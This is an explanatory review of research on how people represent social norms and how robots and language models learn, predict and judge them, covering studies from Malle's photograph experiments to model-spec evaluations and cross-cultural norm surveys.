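People accepted 97.2 percent of the local permissions and 66.1 percent of the imported ones. The rates were 99 and 43 percent for the library, and 99 and 75 percent for the jogging path. People took only about 1.1 seconds to accept a local action.

The two experiments measure context specificity in different senses. The actions that come to mind for a library are almost entirely different from those that come to mind for a jogging path, but many actions are allowed in both places. An agent that permitted only the top seven library actions would wrongly treat walking to the shelves as forbidden.

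### Why people list fewer prohibitions

*Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations* (Malle, Austerweil and colleagues, 2021) compared the types of norm. In the typing task, 119 people saw the same eight scenes, each with a sentence giving them a role, such as farm worker. The researchers took the ten most common norms of each type for each scene and counted how many appeared in no other scene's top ten. The last four rows of the table come from the recognition task, in which people answered yes or no to local and imported actions.

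| | Prescriptions | Permissions | Prohibitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms typed per scene | 6.4 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Average share of people who typed a top-ten norm | 37% | 38% | 27% |
| Top-ten norms found in one scene only | 87.5% | 82.5% | 48.8% |
| "Yes" to local actions | 95% | 98% | 83% |
| "Yes" to imported actions | 51% | 65% | 68% |
| Time to say "yes" to a local action | 1.09 s | 1.10 s | 1.52 s |
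| Time to say "yes" to an imported action | 1.33 s | 1.32 s | 1.37 s |

The recognition task has the same design as the second 2017 experiment, and both papers report recruiting 360 people. The two papers may describe the same participants, so it would be unwise to count them as independent confirmation.

Malle and colleagues explain the difference by the purpose of each type of norm. A prescription tells people what to do, so it helps if a place brings its prescriptions to mind at once. A prohibition is useful only when someone is considering the forbidden act. Some beaches permit nudity and others need an explicit rule against it, but no beach needs a rule against murder. On this account, people in a library already have "be quiet" in mind, but have to think of an action before they can check whether it is forbidden.

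The reaction times fit this explanation fairly well. People recognised local prescriptions about a quarter of a second faster than imported ones, as if the photograph had already brought them to mind. But they recognised local prohibitions more slowly than imported ones, which the researchers could not explain. Preliminary results from a further study with new scenes suggested that people were equally slow to recognise both kinds of prohibition.

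But some prohibitions may apply in more places. If shouting is forbidden in libraries, boardrooms and restaurants, it will appear on several lists, and people will be right to say yes when it appears as an import. Malle and colleagues reply with d′, a measure from signal detection theory of how well people's answers separate local actions from imported ones. It was 1.44 for prescriptions and only 0.50 for prohibitions, and they conclude that people have real difficulty telling local prohibitions from imported ones. But d′ counts every yes to an import as a mistake, even when the prohibition does apply, so the low score could still reflect wide applicability. The slow and less reliable answers to *local* prohibitions are better evidence of the difficulty, since wide applicability would not explain them.

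The team repeated the typing task with 120 people for each type of norm. They replaced "not allowed" with "forbidden", in case the word "not" had slowed people down, and found the same differences. They also asked some participants what came to mind when they saw the pictures. For the restaurant, only one of the ten most common prescriptions matched one of the ten most common associations, so the original task seems to bring out norms and not just ideas associated with restaurants.

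The missing prohibitions could be a problem for a robot. People do not list "no murder" for a beach because it would never occur to them to commit murder there. A planning program that searches through every sequence of actions may consider anything that achieves its goal, including acts that no participant thought to forbid. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* notes that comparing every possible step with every norm would take too long. It suggests that the agent let the prescriptions for the context guide most of its planning, and ask for clarification when a goal is not among them. This would keep a hospital robot from setting itself new tasks, but it could still carry out a prescription such as "deliver the medication" in many objectionable ways.

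### From "suggested" to "forbidden"

With three deontic operators, a prohibition on talking on the phone in a train has the same form as a prohibition on pushing another passenger to the ground. *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* (Malle, 2020) tested whether people share finer grades of prohibition, using the order in which they place terms such as "frowned upon" and "forbidden". People would have no reason to agree on that order if the terms were just synonyms.

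Across four studies, English speakers on Mechanical Turk ranked or rated such terms. In the last one, they imagined that someone was teaching them the norms of a community they were joining. They then rated how strongly the community wanted people to do something, or not to do it, if the teacher called it "expected" or "barred". The scale ran from 1 ("a little bit") to 11 ("extremely"). Malle kept five terms on each side that people reliably told apart:

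| Prescriptions | Mean rating | Prohibitions | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required | 10.3 | Forbidden | 10.6 |
| Expected | 8.9 | Barred | 9.5 |
| Called for | 7.3 | Unacceptable | 7.3 |
| Encouraged | 6.3 | Objectionable | 5.9 |
| Suggested | 5.4 | Frowned upon | 4.3 |

Individual answers in this study correlated with the group's at 0.74 or better on average, where 1 is perfect agreement. In the third study, participants agreed less about prescriptions, with an average correlation of 0.57. This rose to 0.73 when Malle excluded 15 of the 101 participants because their answers ran opposite to the group's. Some of them had probably misread the scale, but excluding people for disagreeing is bound to raise agreement, so the lower figure is safer.

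The participants rated terms, not actual norms. Their answers show that "frowned upon" is weaker than "forbidden", but not that people hold a norm about phone calls on trains with a particular strength. Malle also leaves open whether a term keeps its strength when people apply it to different acts, and whether the steps between terms are equal. Still, a robot could use the scale to interpret instructions. If a nurse tells it that entering without knocking is "frowned upon" and that leaving a medicine trolley unattended is "forbidden", it can work out that it should enter without knocking when it can't avoid breaking one of the rules.

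### A norm with an interval of belief

In their full form, the library norms of Sarathy and colleagues each start with an interval:

[0.9, 1] :: in(library, X) ⇒ O state(X, quiet)

[0.8, 0.95] :: in(library, X) ⇒ P action(X, reading)

[0.9, 1] :: in(library, X) ⇒ F action(X, yelling)

[0, 0.3] :: in(library, X) ⇒ O action(X, talking)

[0.3, 0.6] :: in(library, X) ⇒ F action(X, talking)

The intervals come from Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for reasoning from incomplete evidence. It distributes a total "mass" of 1 over sets of possibilities, and can leave some of it on a set without dividing it among the members. The lower end of the interval is the *belief* in a statement A, which adds up all the mass that supports A. The upper end is its *plausibility*, which is whatever remains after subtracting the mass that supports the opposite:

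Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A)

In the last norm, [0.3, 0.6] therefore means that 0.3 of the mass supports a ban on talking, 0.4 counts against one, and 0.3 is uncommitted. A single probability of 0.45 would not distinguish this case from [0, 1], where the agent has no evidence, or from [0.45, 0.45], where it has plenty of evidence on both sides.

The intervals for a ban on talking, [0.3, 0.6], and a duty to talk, [0, 0.3], are both 0.3 wide, although Sarathy and colleagues describe the first as wider. The intervals differ in the evidence against each norm, which is 0.4 for the ban and 0.7 for the duty.

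In the example, the agent has a belief of 0.9 that people must be quiet but only 0.3 that they must not talk. These beliefs are consistent only if some talking counts as quiet. If talking always breaks the quiet, then in Standard Deontic Logic the duty to be quiet entails a ban on talking, so the second belief should be at least as high as the first. The learning program would not detect such a conflict, because it learns norms in separate groups, each with one context and one operator.

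When the researchers asked whether talking was allowed in the library, 42 percent of people said yes. The community may have been split, or most people may have agreed that a whisper was fine but a conversation was not. Answers to a yes-or-no question can't distinguish between these two explanations.

### Three pieces of evidence

Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, give the clearest account of how an agent updates an interval. It applies the same rule to the lower and the upper bound:

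new bound = p₁ × old bound + p₂ × bound from the new evidence

The weights p₁ and p₂ add up to 1 and determine how much the agent relies on what it already believes. Suppose they are 0.7 and 0.3, and an agent entering its first library has to determine whether talking is forbidden. It starts from [0, 1]. Clear evidence for the ban contributes [1, 1], and clear evidence against it contributes [0, 0].

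| Evidence | Contribution | Interval afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | [0, 1] |
| A visitor talks at the desk | [0, 0] | [0, 0.7] |
| A second visitor talks | [0, 0] | [0, 0.49] |
| A sign reads "No talking" | [1, 1] | [0.3, 0.64] |

In the last row, the lower bound is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, and the upper bound is 0.7 × 0.49 + 0.3 × 1 ≈ 0.64. The agent ends up close to the interval in the library example.

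If the agent had seen the sign first, it would have finished at about [0.15, 0.49], because later evidence counts for more. This weighting is useful if the rules have recently changed, but otherwise there seems to be little reason for the order of the evidence to matter. A designer can reduce the effect by changing the weights as evidence accumulates, and can also give more weight to evidence from a librarian than from a visitor.

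In this example the interval shrinks by 30 percent with every clear piece of evidence, whether or not it agrees with the rest. The interval's width therefore depends on how much evidence the agent has, and its position depends on what the evidence favours. A weighted average and a count would store the same information. Dempster-Shafer theory is more useful when the evidence is vague. If a plant hides half of a sign, and the agent can only tell that the sign forbids either talking or eating, it can assign mass to the pair without choosing between them.

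A more serious problem is that the first two rows count talking as evidence against the rule, although the visitors may know they are breaking it. In Bicchieri's terms, the update mixes evidence for an empirical expectation (the visitors' behaviour) with evidence for a normative one (the sign).

The experiments avoided this problem because the program did not observe anyone. Sarathy and colleagues gave it 30 participants' answers about whether each of six actions was allowed in the library, and did the same for the jogging path. Four of the actions were the same in both places. The program's intervals narrowed around the share of people who had said yes, so it learned, for instance, that running is acceptable on the path but not in the library. The program can track norms by context, but the experiments did not show that it could learn them by observation.

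### Two agents at the boardroom door

Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle then tested what happens when an agent is unsure where it is. They simulated two agents that move from a library into a boardroom and learn what is permitted in each. Agent 1 always knows which room it is in. Agent 2 becomes uncertain near the door, so it counts the evidence it gets there towards both rooms.

| Permission | People who said yes | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
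|---|---|---|---|
| Talking in the library | 42% | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| Talking in the boardroom | 100% | [0.62, 1.0] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| Walking in the library | 91% | [0.57, 0.94] | [0.45, 0.67] |
| Walking in the boardroom | 32% | [0.21, 0.57] | [0.33, 0.55] |

The survey figure falls within all four of Agent 1's intervals and outside all four of Agent 2's, though just outside one of them. Agent 2 is also more confident, with narrower intervals, because it used the evidence from the doorway twice.

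An agent can thus tell from an interval that it has little evidence, but not that it has assigned the evidence to the wrong place. Sarathy and colleagues suggest that such an agent could compare its intervals with the survey figures and learn to recognise contexts better, but they leave the question of how it would become aware of the differences to later work.

### A robot that asks questions

Other researchers adopted the method. *Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Learning of Indirect Speech Act Comprehension Norms* applies it to polite requests, where people don't say directly what they want. Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, put context-specific norms on a Pepper, the humanoid robot model used in the CARESSES trial.

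They drove Pepper to ten places at Penn State University: two bathrooms, two classrooms, two libraries, two offices and two kitchens. At each place, Pepper turned its head to film the room and compared the images with what it had stored about earlier places. It then either named the type of room or said that the type was new, and the experimenter typed in the right answer. Pepper was correct at four of the five places whose type was new to it, and at four of the five whose type it had already met.

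It then asked up to three randomly chosen yes-or-no questions about whether one of six actions, such as talking quietly or walking, was permitted. The questions took about ten seconds. The experimenter answered that talking quietly was not permitted in the first library but was permitted in the second.

The first answer Pepper received about any norm set the interval to [0, 0] or [1, 1], so one reply made it completely certain. After the two conflicting answers about libraries, the interval was [0, 0.5]. Under the rule of Sarathy and colleagues, the second answer would have raised the lower bound as well. Pepper also learned [0, 0.5] for being quiet in a classroom, so the answer at one classroom was that being quiet was not permitted. This might be sensible for a robot there to teach, but the norm Pepper stored did not include roles.

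Ayub and Wagner measured how well Pepper recognised places and how long the process took, but not whether the norms were right. The experimenter based the answers on the earlier norm studies, without consulting the people who worked in those offices or cooked in those kitchens. Pepper did not act on what it had learned; Ayub and Wagner left that for future work. Their study advanced on the earlier ones by having a robot identify a context from its own camera and attach norms to it, whereas Sarathy and colleagues had supplied the contexts.

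### What a norm-competent agent needs

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, from 2019, turns the findings about people into six demands on a machine:

| Human norms | What the agent needs |
|---|---|
| Come as prescriptions, prohibitions and permissions | A separate link from each type to its planning |
| Depend on context | The ability to recognise a context and activate its norms |
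| Are more or less widely followed | An estimate of how many people comply |
| Are more or less strongly demanded | An estimate of strength |
| Can conflict | A way to keep the total cost of violations low |
| Are organised in memory | A network with central and peripheral norms |

The experiments with photographs support context dependence well, but the claim that norms form a network is more speculative. When people typed norms for the library, some norms clustered together and the common ones came early, but the paper presents a core and a periphery only as a plausible hypothesis.

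It is also uncertain how a context activates its norms. An agent might infer from features such as shelves, desks and silence that it is in a library, and then activate the library's norms. Or each feature might activate its own norms without the agent ever classifying the place. This second model could handle a staff party among the bookshelves, where the wine glasses and the shelves would each activate their own norms, but the agent would still have to decide which norms take priority. The paper suggests that an agent could also use its guesses about the norms to correct its guesses about the context, and vice versa.

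The numbers in these proposals do not always mean the same thing. In the library example, a value near 1 means the agent is confident that a norm holds. In the 2019 paper, the value is the norm's strength, with 0 for prohibited, 0.5 for permitted and 1 for prescribed, and the interval around it represents how widely people follow the norm. If half of a community insists on hats in a place of worship and the other half forbids them, the average is 0.5, the same as in a community where nobody cares about hats. Only the width of the interval could distinguish the two cases, and a wide interval might also mean that the agent has seen very little evidence.

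Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, avoid this by storing the parts separately:

N = ⟨S, C, A, Dᶠ, P⟩

S is the community, C the context and A the action. D is the deontic operator, whose force f runs from −1 for the strongest prohibition to +1 for the strongest prescription. P is the share of the community that complies. If a social circle insists on thank-you notes but few of its members send them, the norm has a high f and a low P.

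Both papers then discuss how an agent could learn such norms. The 2019 paper distinguishes four kinds of incomplete evidence. Explicit instructions are direct but rare, since few rules appear on signs. Behaviour reveals prescriptions better than prohibitions, because someone who obeys a prohibition usually does nothing observable. It also mixes norms with desires, as with the queue and the milk in a café. Consequences help to separate the two, since everyone in a queue would rather be served at once, which suggests that they wait because of a norm.

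The fourth kind, approval and disapproval, is also lopsided. People scold someone who jumps the queue, but they don't usually praise those who wait. Anderson et al. (2024) state the point in their title, *Praise is for actions that are neither expected nor required*. An agent that learned only from praise would therefore learn least about what people most firmly demand. If it learned only from scolding, it would have to break norms or watch others break them, and it would have few chances to do so in a well-behaved community.

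The 2019 paper concludes that the safest approach is to give the agent a starting set of norms and let it learn the rest. The 2020 paper sketches this approach for a robot that assists nurses. Researchers would collect the starting norms from the typing and recognition tasks, training manuals, and interviews with hospital staff. The robot would then propose plans in a simulated hospital, and people would correct them. This is an early version of the learning through interaction that others developed from 2022.

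In this design, even efficiency is a norm, perhaps with a force of 0.3, so that the robot can weigh saving time against being polite. The robot is penalized for breaking a norm but not rewarded for keeping one, because otherwise it could collect endless rewards just for not crashing into things. It consults a supervisor when a choice between norms is too delicate. Malle and colleagues had not yet tested the full model when they published it.

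### Ninety societies

The starting norms would be only as good as the sample of people and places they came from. The participants in the photograph studies were Mechanical Turk workers who answered in English. The researchers chose public places because these were the most likely to have shared norms, and chose scenes that differed clearly from each other. Both choices probably raised the measured agreement and context specificity. Eight restaurants would presumably have more norms in common than a cave, a boardroom and a public bathroom, though Malle and colleagues point out that formal and informal restaurants differ too. Agreement might be lower for private homes, where families differ on, for example, whether children may leave the table when they like.

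A still photograph also leaves out what has just happened. In a library, a brief whisper into a phone is acceptable if the phone has just rung, but a photograph of someone holding the phone can't show that it rang.

The closest thing to a test in other cultures is the survey in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025). It asked 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms, each concerning a behaviour in a particular situation. According to Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025), the similarities between societies are much greater than the differences. Societies that emphasise individual rights and wellbeing are usually more permissive, but can be stricter about behaviour that harms or disturbs others. Societies that emphasise tradition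 and group loyalty are stricter about behaviour that people consider vulgar, even if it harms nobody. *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies* reports that people still objected to the same behaviours in the same situations as in data from 20 years earlier.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse a starting set of norms in another country, but the survey does not replicate the photograph studies. Participants judged behaviours that the researchers had listed, as in the recognition task, rather than thinking of norms themselves. We therefore cannot tell from the survey whether a photograph of a library would bring the same norms to mind in Sweden and Somalia, or whether prohibitions are harder to think of in both countries.

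## Language models compared with human judgements of norms, from 2020

Malle and colleagues planned to collect a hospital robot's starting norms from surveys, manuals and interviews. A language model has already learned many such norms from a vast amount of text in which people complain about their neighbours, apologise for being late and ask strangers who was in the wrong. At first, researchers wrote large collections of norms to train models on, rather than relying on what the models had already learned.

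One of these, *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), uses 104,000 one-sentence situations. About 60 percent were titles of posts on two Reddit forums, one for confessions and one for personal disputes. The rest came from short everyday stories and the Dear Abby advice column. Crowd workers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb for these situations, as if teaching a five-year-old how to behave. Each rule combines a judgement with an action, as in "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". For the situation "Punching a friend who stole from me", the rules include that it is unacceptable to injure a person, that people should not steal, and that it is OK to want revenge.

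Workers also labelled the rules and actions with 12 attributes, such as legality and cultural pressure. One attribute is how many people would probably agree with the rule, which is close to Bicchieri's normative expectation. A model trained on the collection could write relevant rules for new situations, but it was less reliable when asked for a rule with particular attributes. Its scores on that task ranged from 0.28 to 0.91 out of 1, depending on the attribute.

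These rules contain little context. Running a blender at 5am is rude in a block of flats but normal in the kitchen of a café that opens at six.

### Spitting at the dentist's

*NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) made context part of each norm. The researchers gave workers a setting and a behaviour, and asked when people would consider the behaviour expected, okay or unexpected. Workers answered by combining four kinds of conditions: the environment (such as the time of day or the country), people's roles, their attributes (such as age), and what else they are doing. This produced 155,000 norms.

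In one example, the setting is a dentist's office and the behaviour is spitting. Spitting is unexpected if either of these lines is true:

role is dentist

role is patient AND behaviour is checking in

Suppose a program's only input is that Ana is a patient. The first line is false, and the program cannot yet evaluate the second. If further input shows that she is checking in at the reception desk, the second line is true and spitting is unexpected. If it shows that she is in the chair rinsing her mouth, neither line is true, and a separate entry could label spitting as okay or even expected.

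New information can thus reverse a label, as in Governatori and Rotolo's defeasible logic. But NormBank has no ranking of rules, so workers have to write out the combinations that matter. A program cannot always work out the label for a combination from the labels for its parts. Ziems and colleagues point out that it is usually fine to drink soda while working, and fine for a waiter to drink soda, but not for a waiter to drink soda while working.

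The labels do not separate empirical from normative expectations. "Unexpected" covers both what is taboo and what is merely very unlikely, so a patient who recited a poem while checking in would get the same label as one who spat.

The workers all lived in the United States, and other people judged only 55 percent of a sample of their entries to be fully correct. Some of this disagreement reflects differences in what the judges knew. One judge marked honouring one's ancestors as normal for Cambodians at Cambodian New Year, while another, who did not know the tradition, marked it as unexpected.

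Ziems and colleagues used a language model, GPT-3, to suggest the roles and many of the behaviours in NormBank. They then showed it a few finished entries and had it write the conditions for others. Judges rated 61 percent of the entries from the newest version of GPT-3 as correct, a slightly higher share than for the entries people had written, although GPT-3 tended towards more typical cases.

### Predicting people's ratings

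Researchers could now ask a model about norms directly, without first collecting data. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview. 555 Americans each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Four models estimated the average rating of every scenario.

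| Model | Average error | People who were further from the average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

The comparison favours the models, because the people were not trying to predict the average rating. Someone who gave reading in church a 9 was stating an opinion and may have known that others would rate it lower. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differ, but argue that people who rate appropriateness are largely reporting what they think the shared norm is. Asking people to predict the average too would show how much this difference matters.

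The largest errors suggest that the models' estimates were sometimes based on a different situation from the one people had in mind. People gave reading in church an average rating of 6.4, but three of the models estimated between 2.4 and 4.9. People were probably thinking of hymns and scripture, while the models' estimates would fit reading a novel. All four models also underrated mumbling at the movies, which is rude in most conversations but is the least disruptive way to talk during a film. Because the models' errors were correlated, a designer who checks one model's answers against another's will miss some of them.

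### Violations in a household

An agent also has to notice violations among many events that don't matter. *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (He, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 80 computer-generated stories about a couple, Emily and Peter, and their two young children. Each story is a list of 6 to 30 events, such as someone entering or leaving a room, someone moving an object, a phone ringing or a cat meowing. The models received ten household norms, such as not entering an occupied bathroom, and had to decide which of them someone had violated. Three people judged each story, and their majority vote determined the right answers.

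ChatGPT-4 was correct 86 percent of the time, Mixtral 81 percent and Llama 2 (the 7B version) 58 percent. But ChatGPT-4 missed 51 percent of the violations that people found, while raising a false alarm in 4 percent of the other cases. If v is the share of cases with a violation, then

0.51v + 0.04(1 − v) = 0.14

which makes v about 0.21. A program that always answered "no violation" would therefore have scored about 79 percent, close to Mixtral's result.

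The models did worst on the norm that fruit and vegetables, except bananas, belong in the refrigerator. ChatGPT-4 scored 62.5 percent on it and Llama 2 only 21 percent. He et al. suspect that the rule conflicted with what the models had learned about where people keep such food.

Some of ChatGPT-4's misses may have been due to caution. It often answered "cannot be determined", which the researchers counted as "no". The human participants could also choose this answer but never did, even though one norm required whoever was closest to the phone to pick it up and the stories did not include a floor plan. They apparently supplied the missing facts themselves, like the students who filled in missing steps of a restaurant visit.

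### Reading a story and seeing it

*Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) compares how well five models understand norms in text and in pictures. It uses 30 short stories about knocking on doors, littering, queuing, punctuality and giving up one's seat to the elderly, and a four-panel comic strip of each. In the stories, someone keeps or breaks the norm, and bystanders praise, advise or scold them, or do nothing. In the most complex version, someone also punishes bystanders for failing to object. This involves a metanorm, a norm about how to respond to violations. The models answered eight questions about each story, including what the norm was and whether anyone had broken it.

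| Model | Text | Comic strips |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.8% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (72B) | 97.5% | 85.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 76.7% |
| Average of all five | 95.3% | 83.6% |

The other two models were Gemini 2.0 Flash and InternVL3.

The text was probably easier partly because its writer had already interpreted the scene. In one story, James watches Emma throw a cup into a bin and "offers a meaningful gesture of praise". Someone looking at the comic strip sees only a movement of the hand or head and has to work out that it means praise, as a robot with a camera would.

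The models were least accurate on the metanorm stories, with a median accuracy of 75 percent. One of the eight questions was whether anyone punished people who had failed to punish a violator. The right answer is "no" in five of the six versions of each story, so a model could score 83 percent on this question by always answering "no", without understanding it.

GPT-4o performed best, but it had also written the stories and drawn the strips. It still came first when another program redrew the six littering strips, though the stories stayed the same. Two of the researchers decided the correct answers. Outsiders who checked two of the five norms agreed with them at least 95 percent of the time, so these were mostly clear cases.

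Newer models still differ from people in what they predict will follow a norm violation. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), which included GPT-5.2, found that models predict more punishment and intervention than people do, and that the models' answers vary less. Open-source models overestimated onlookers' anger by up to 27 percent. An agent that relied on such predictions would expect a scolding where most people would ignore the violation.

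### Which mug the speaker means

A robot may also need a norm to understand a request. Lemaignan and colleagues' robot chose between objects by checking which ones the speaker could see, but this doesn't help if the speaker can see them all. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone in a shared kitchen who asks for a mug when one nearby is clean and two contain old coffee. The speaker probably wants the clean one to drink from, but if they were washing up, they would want the dirty ones.

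They wrote 120 such questions, based on seven norms and two conflicts between norms, and asked 210 people which object or objects the speaker meant. They kept the 51 questions in which the object they expected got or tied for the most votes. A program then made 9,000 variations by changing the objects and rooms. Twelve models answered these, first from a description of the scene alone. In another round, the models also received a version of the scene in formal logic and a list of the norms.

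| Model | Description only | With logic and norms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57.0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.6% | 93.6% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 44.8% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3 3B | 33.7% | 26.6% |
| Average of all twelve | About 45% | 70.5% |

The formal logic alone made little difference, so the improvement came from the norms. Abrams and colleagues conclude that the models can follow these kinds of norms but have not learned them well, perhaps because people rarely write down rules such as not using a stranger's toothbrush.

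The human answers suggest another explanation for part of the gap. Even on the 51 retained questions, people chose only the expected object in half of their answers, chose it along with others in a third, and did not choose it at all in the remaining sixth. When a model picked a different object, it may have misunderstood the scene or understood it as many of the participants did. The models could use the list of norms to infer what the researchers had in mind, but the participants had no such list. A robot in a real kitchen could ask whether the person wanted a clean one.

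### Rules written for deployed models

AI companies now write norms for their own models in ordinary language. In 2024, OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, which sets out how it wants its models to behave. It announced a major revision in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). Anthropic's equivalent for its Claude models is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that the company previously used a simple list of principles and now also tries to teach the model why it should act in certain ways.

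These documents shape a model mainly through training. A developer can give a language model a rule and a possible response, and have it judge whether the response complies. The rule doesn't have to be translated into logic first. The judgements are then used as feedback for the model being trained.

This works only if the models have already learned what the words mean. Renaming a class makes no difference to an OWL reasoner, but if someone replaced "harm" with "K17" throughout the Model Spec, the rules about harm would become almost useless, because a model learns most of what "harm" means from other text. The constitution relies even more on this prior learning. It is written mainly for Claude, and it describes Claude with words normally reserved for people, such as "virtue" and "wisdom".

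Writing the rules in ordinary language also lets the public read them. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI argues that people need to know how its models are meant to treat them so that they can question this and suggest improvements. But people who understand "harm" differently from how the model applies it will mispredict its behaviour.

It isn't obvious how many rules the Model Spec contains. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) counts 279 labels in it, most of which mark a principle. Many other principles had no label, and the researchers used an AI coding agent to add 126 more labels.

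### What the rules require

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked 16 models against rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using 2,360 test prompts. In the main test, a company's own model judged whether its responses followed the company's rules. Anthropic's model passed 82 percent of the time, OpenAI's 76 percent and Google's 64 percent. These figures measure consistency more than understanding, because a model that misunderstood a rule could break it when responding, misread it the same way when judging, and pass.

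The Model Spec's rule on imminent harm requires the assistant to try to prevent harm in dangerous situations, but also to avoid advice that could injure someone if followed badly, and to offer a disclaimer and generic advice instead. The judges failed several models for explaining how to perform CPR. Ahmed and colleagues object that the judges followed the rule's narrow wording over its spirit, since CPR prevents imminent harm. But the wording supports the judges, so the fault lies at least partly with the people who wrote the rule, who apparently did not have this case in mind.

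Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, had Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge 5,000 responses against the Model Spec. Each pair of judges agreed on 68 to 77 percent of the responses. For example, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the assistant supplied one. o3 accepted the response because nothing in it was false. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out well-established theories conflicted with the rule on factual accuracy. The judges agreed on the facts and the rule but disagreed on whether an omission counts as an inaccuracy. The study's prompts deliberately set two values against each other, so judges would probably agree more often about ordinary requests.

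How often models agree with people depends just as much on the cases. For *SpecAlign* (2026), two doctoral students and a model checked pairs of responses, one meant to satisfy a rule and the other to violate it. Agreement between any two of the three averaged 95.6 percent, but the researchers had built these pairs to be clear. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) describes a harder test with 180 responses and nine written requirements. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with people at least 80 percent of the time on six of the nine. On whether a response was too flattering, people agreed with each other 90 percent of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all agreed with people much less often. The percentages are rough because each requirement had only 20 responses, but a written definition does little to settle how much praise someone deserves.

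When a model and a person disagree, the model may be the one following the written rules. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) concludes that models apply detailed written rules more faithfully than human annotators, who tend to substitute their own intuitions. This helps if the company wants its rules applied exactly as written, but in the CPR case intuition would probably have produced the answer the rule's writers wanted.

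*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) points out that judges can disagree about whether a rule applies to a case and about which response it favours. Lawyers know both problems from cases such as Hart's example of whether a ban on vehicles in a park covers bicycles. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tries two remedies from American law: giving models principles of interpretation like those that courts use, and repeatedly rewriting a rule to make it less ambiguous. Both showed initial promise in making interpretations more consistent, but models can consistently apply a rule in a way that the people affected by it would reject.

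### One model and ninety societies

Nearly all the human judgements so far came from Americans or from small groups of researchers, students and volunteers. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested models against the earlier survey of 150 everyday norms in 90 societies. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated how people in each society would rate each behaviour. Newer models, including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, were available by the time they finished the study.

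The models underestimated the differences between societies. On average, their estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the survey's ratings did. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. The average correlation between their estimates and the survey was between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match. They did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences in kissing and flirting.

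A model can miss these differences and still be fairly accurate about each society. Because societies agree about most everyday behaviour, a program that always gave the worldwide average would often be close. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest average error within societies, 0.68 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, but the weakest correlation across societies. If a designer used it to write a robot's starting norms for a new country, the robot would have little guidance where that country's norms are unusual.

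Asking in the local language helped only a little. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia gave different ratings on the same Arabic questionnaire, but no model reproduced the difference, in Arabic or in English. When the prompt did not name a society, the models' default answers came closest to the estimates they gave for the United States in three cases out of four. These default answers did not match real Americans' ratings especially well, since the ratings from between 3 and 23 other societies in the survey were closer.

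The survey's samples were not nationally representative, and about 70 percent of the participants were students. This probably doesn't explain the models' errors, because the students' ratings were almost identical to those of the full samples, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its estimates.

### What a matching label can show

A model may label a behaviour as people do but give different reasons for the label, and a test that scores only labels would not detect the difference. Ziems and colleagues gave models the label "unexpected" for drinking milk on an athletic field and had them generate the conditions under which it would apply. GPT-3's conditions were that the person was not the coach and was not hydrating in warm weather. A smaller model trained on NormBank produced a more sensible condition, that the person was an athlete in the middle of playing.

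Later models may also have trained on Social Chemistry and NormBank, which are public, so a high score on either could come partly from memory. He and colleagues and Abrams and colleagues generated new scenes, which reduces this risk, though most models will have trained on plenty of text about familiar subjects such as dirty mugs. This is acceptable if the aim is to test whether a model has learned common norms, because it learns them from such text. Testing whether a model can learn an unfamiliar norm requires norms that cannot have been in its training data, and some researchers have invented them.

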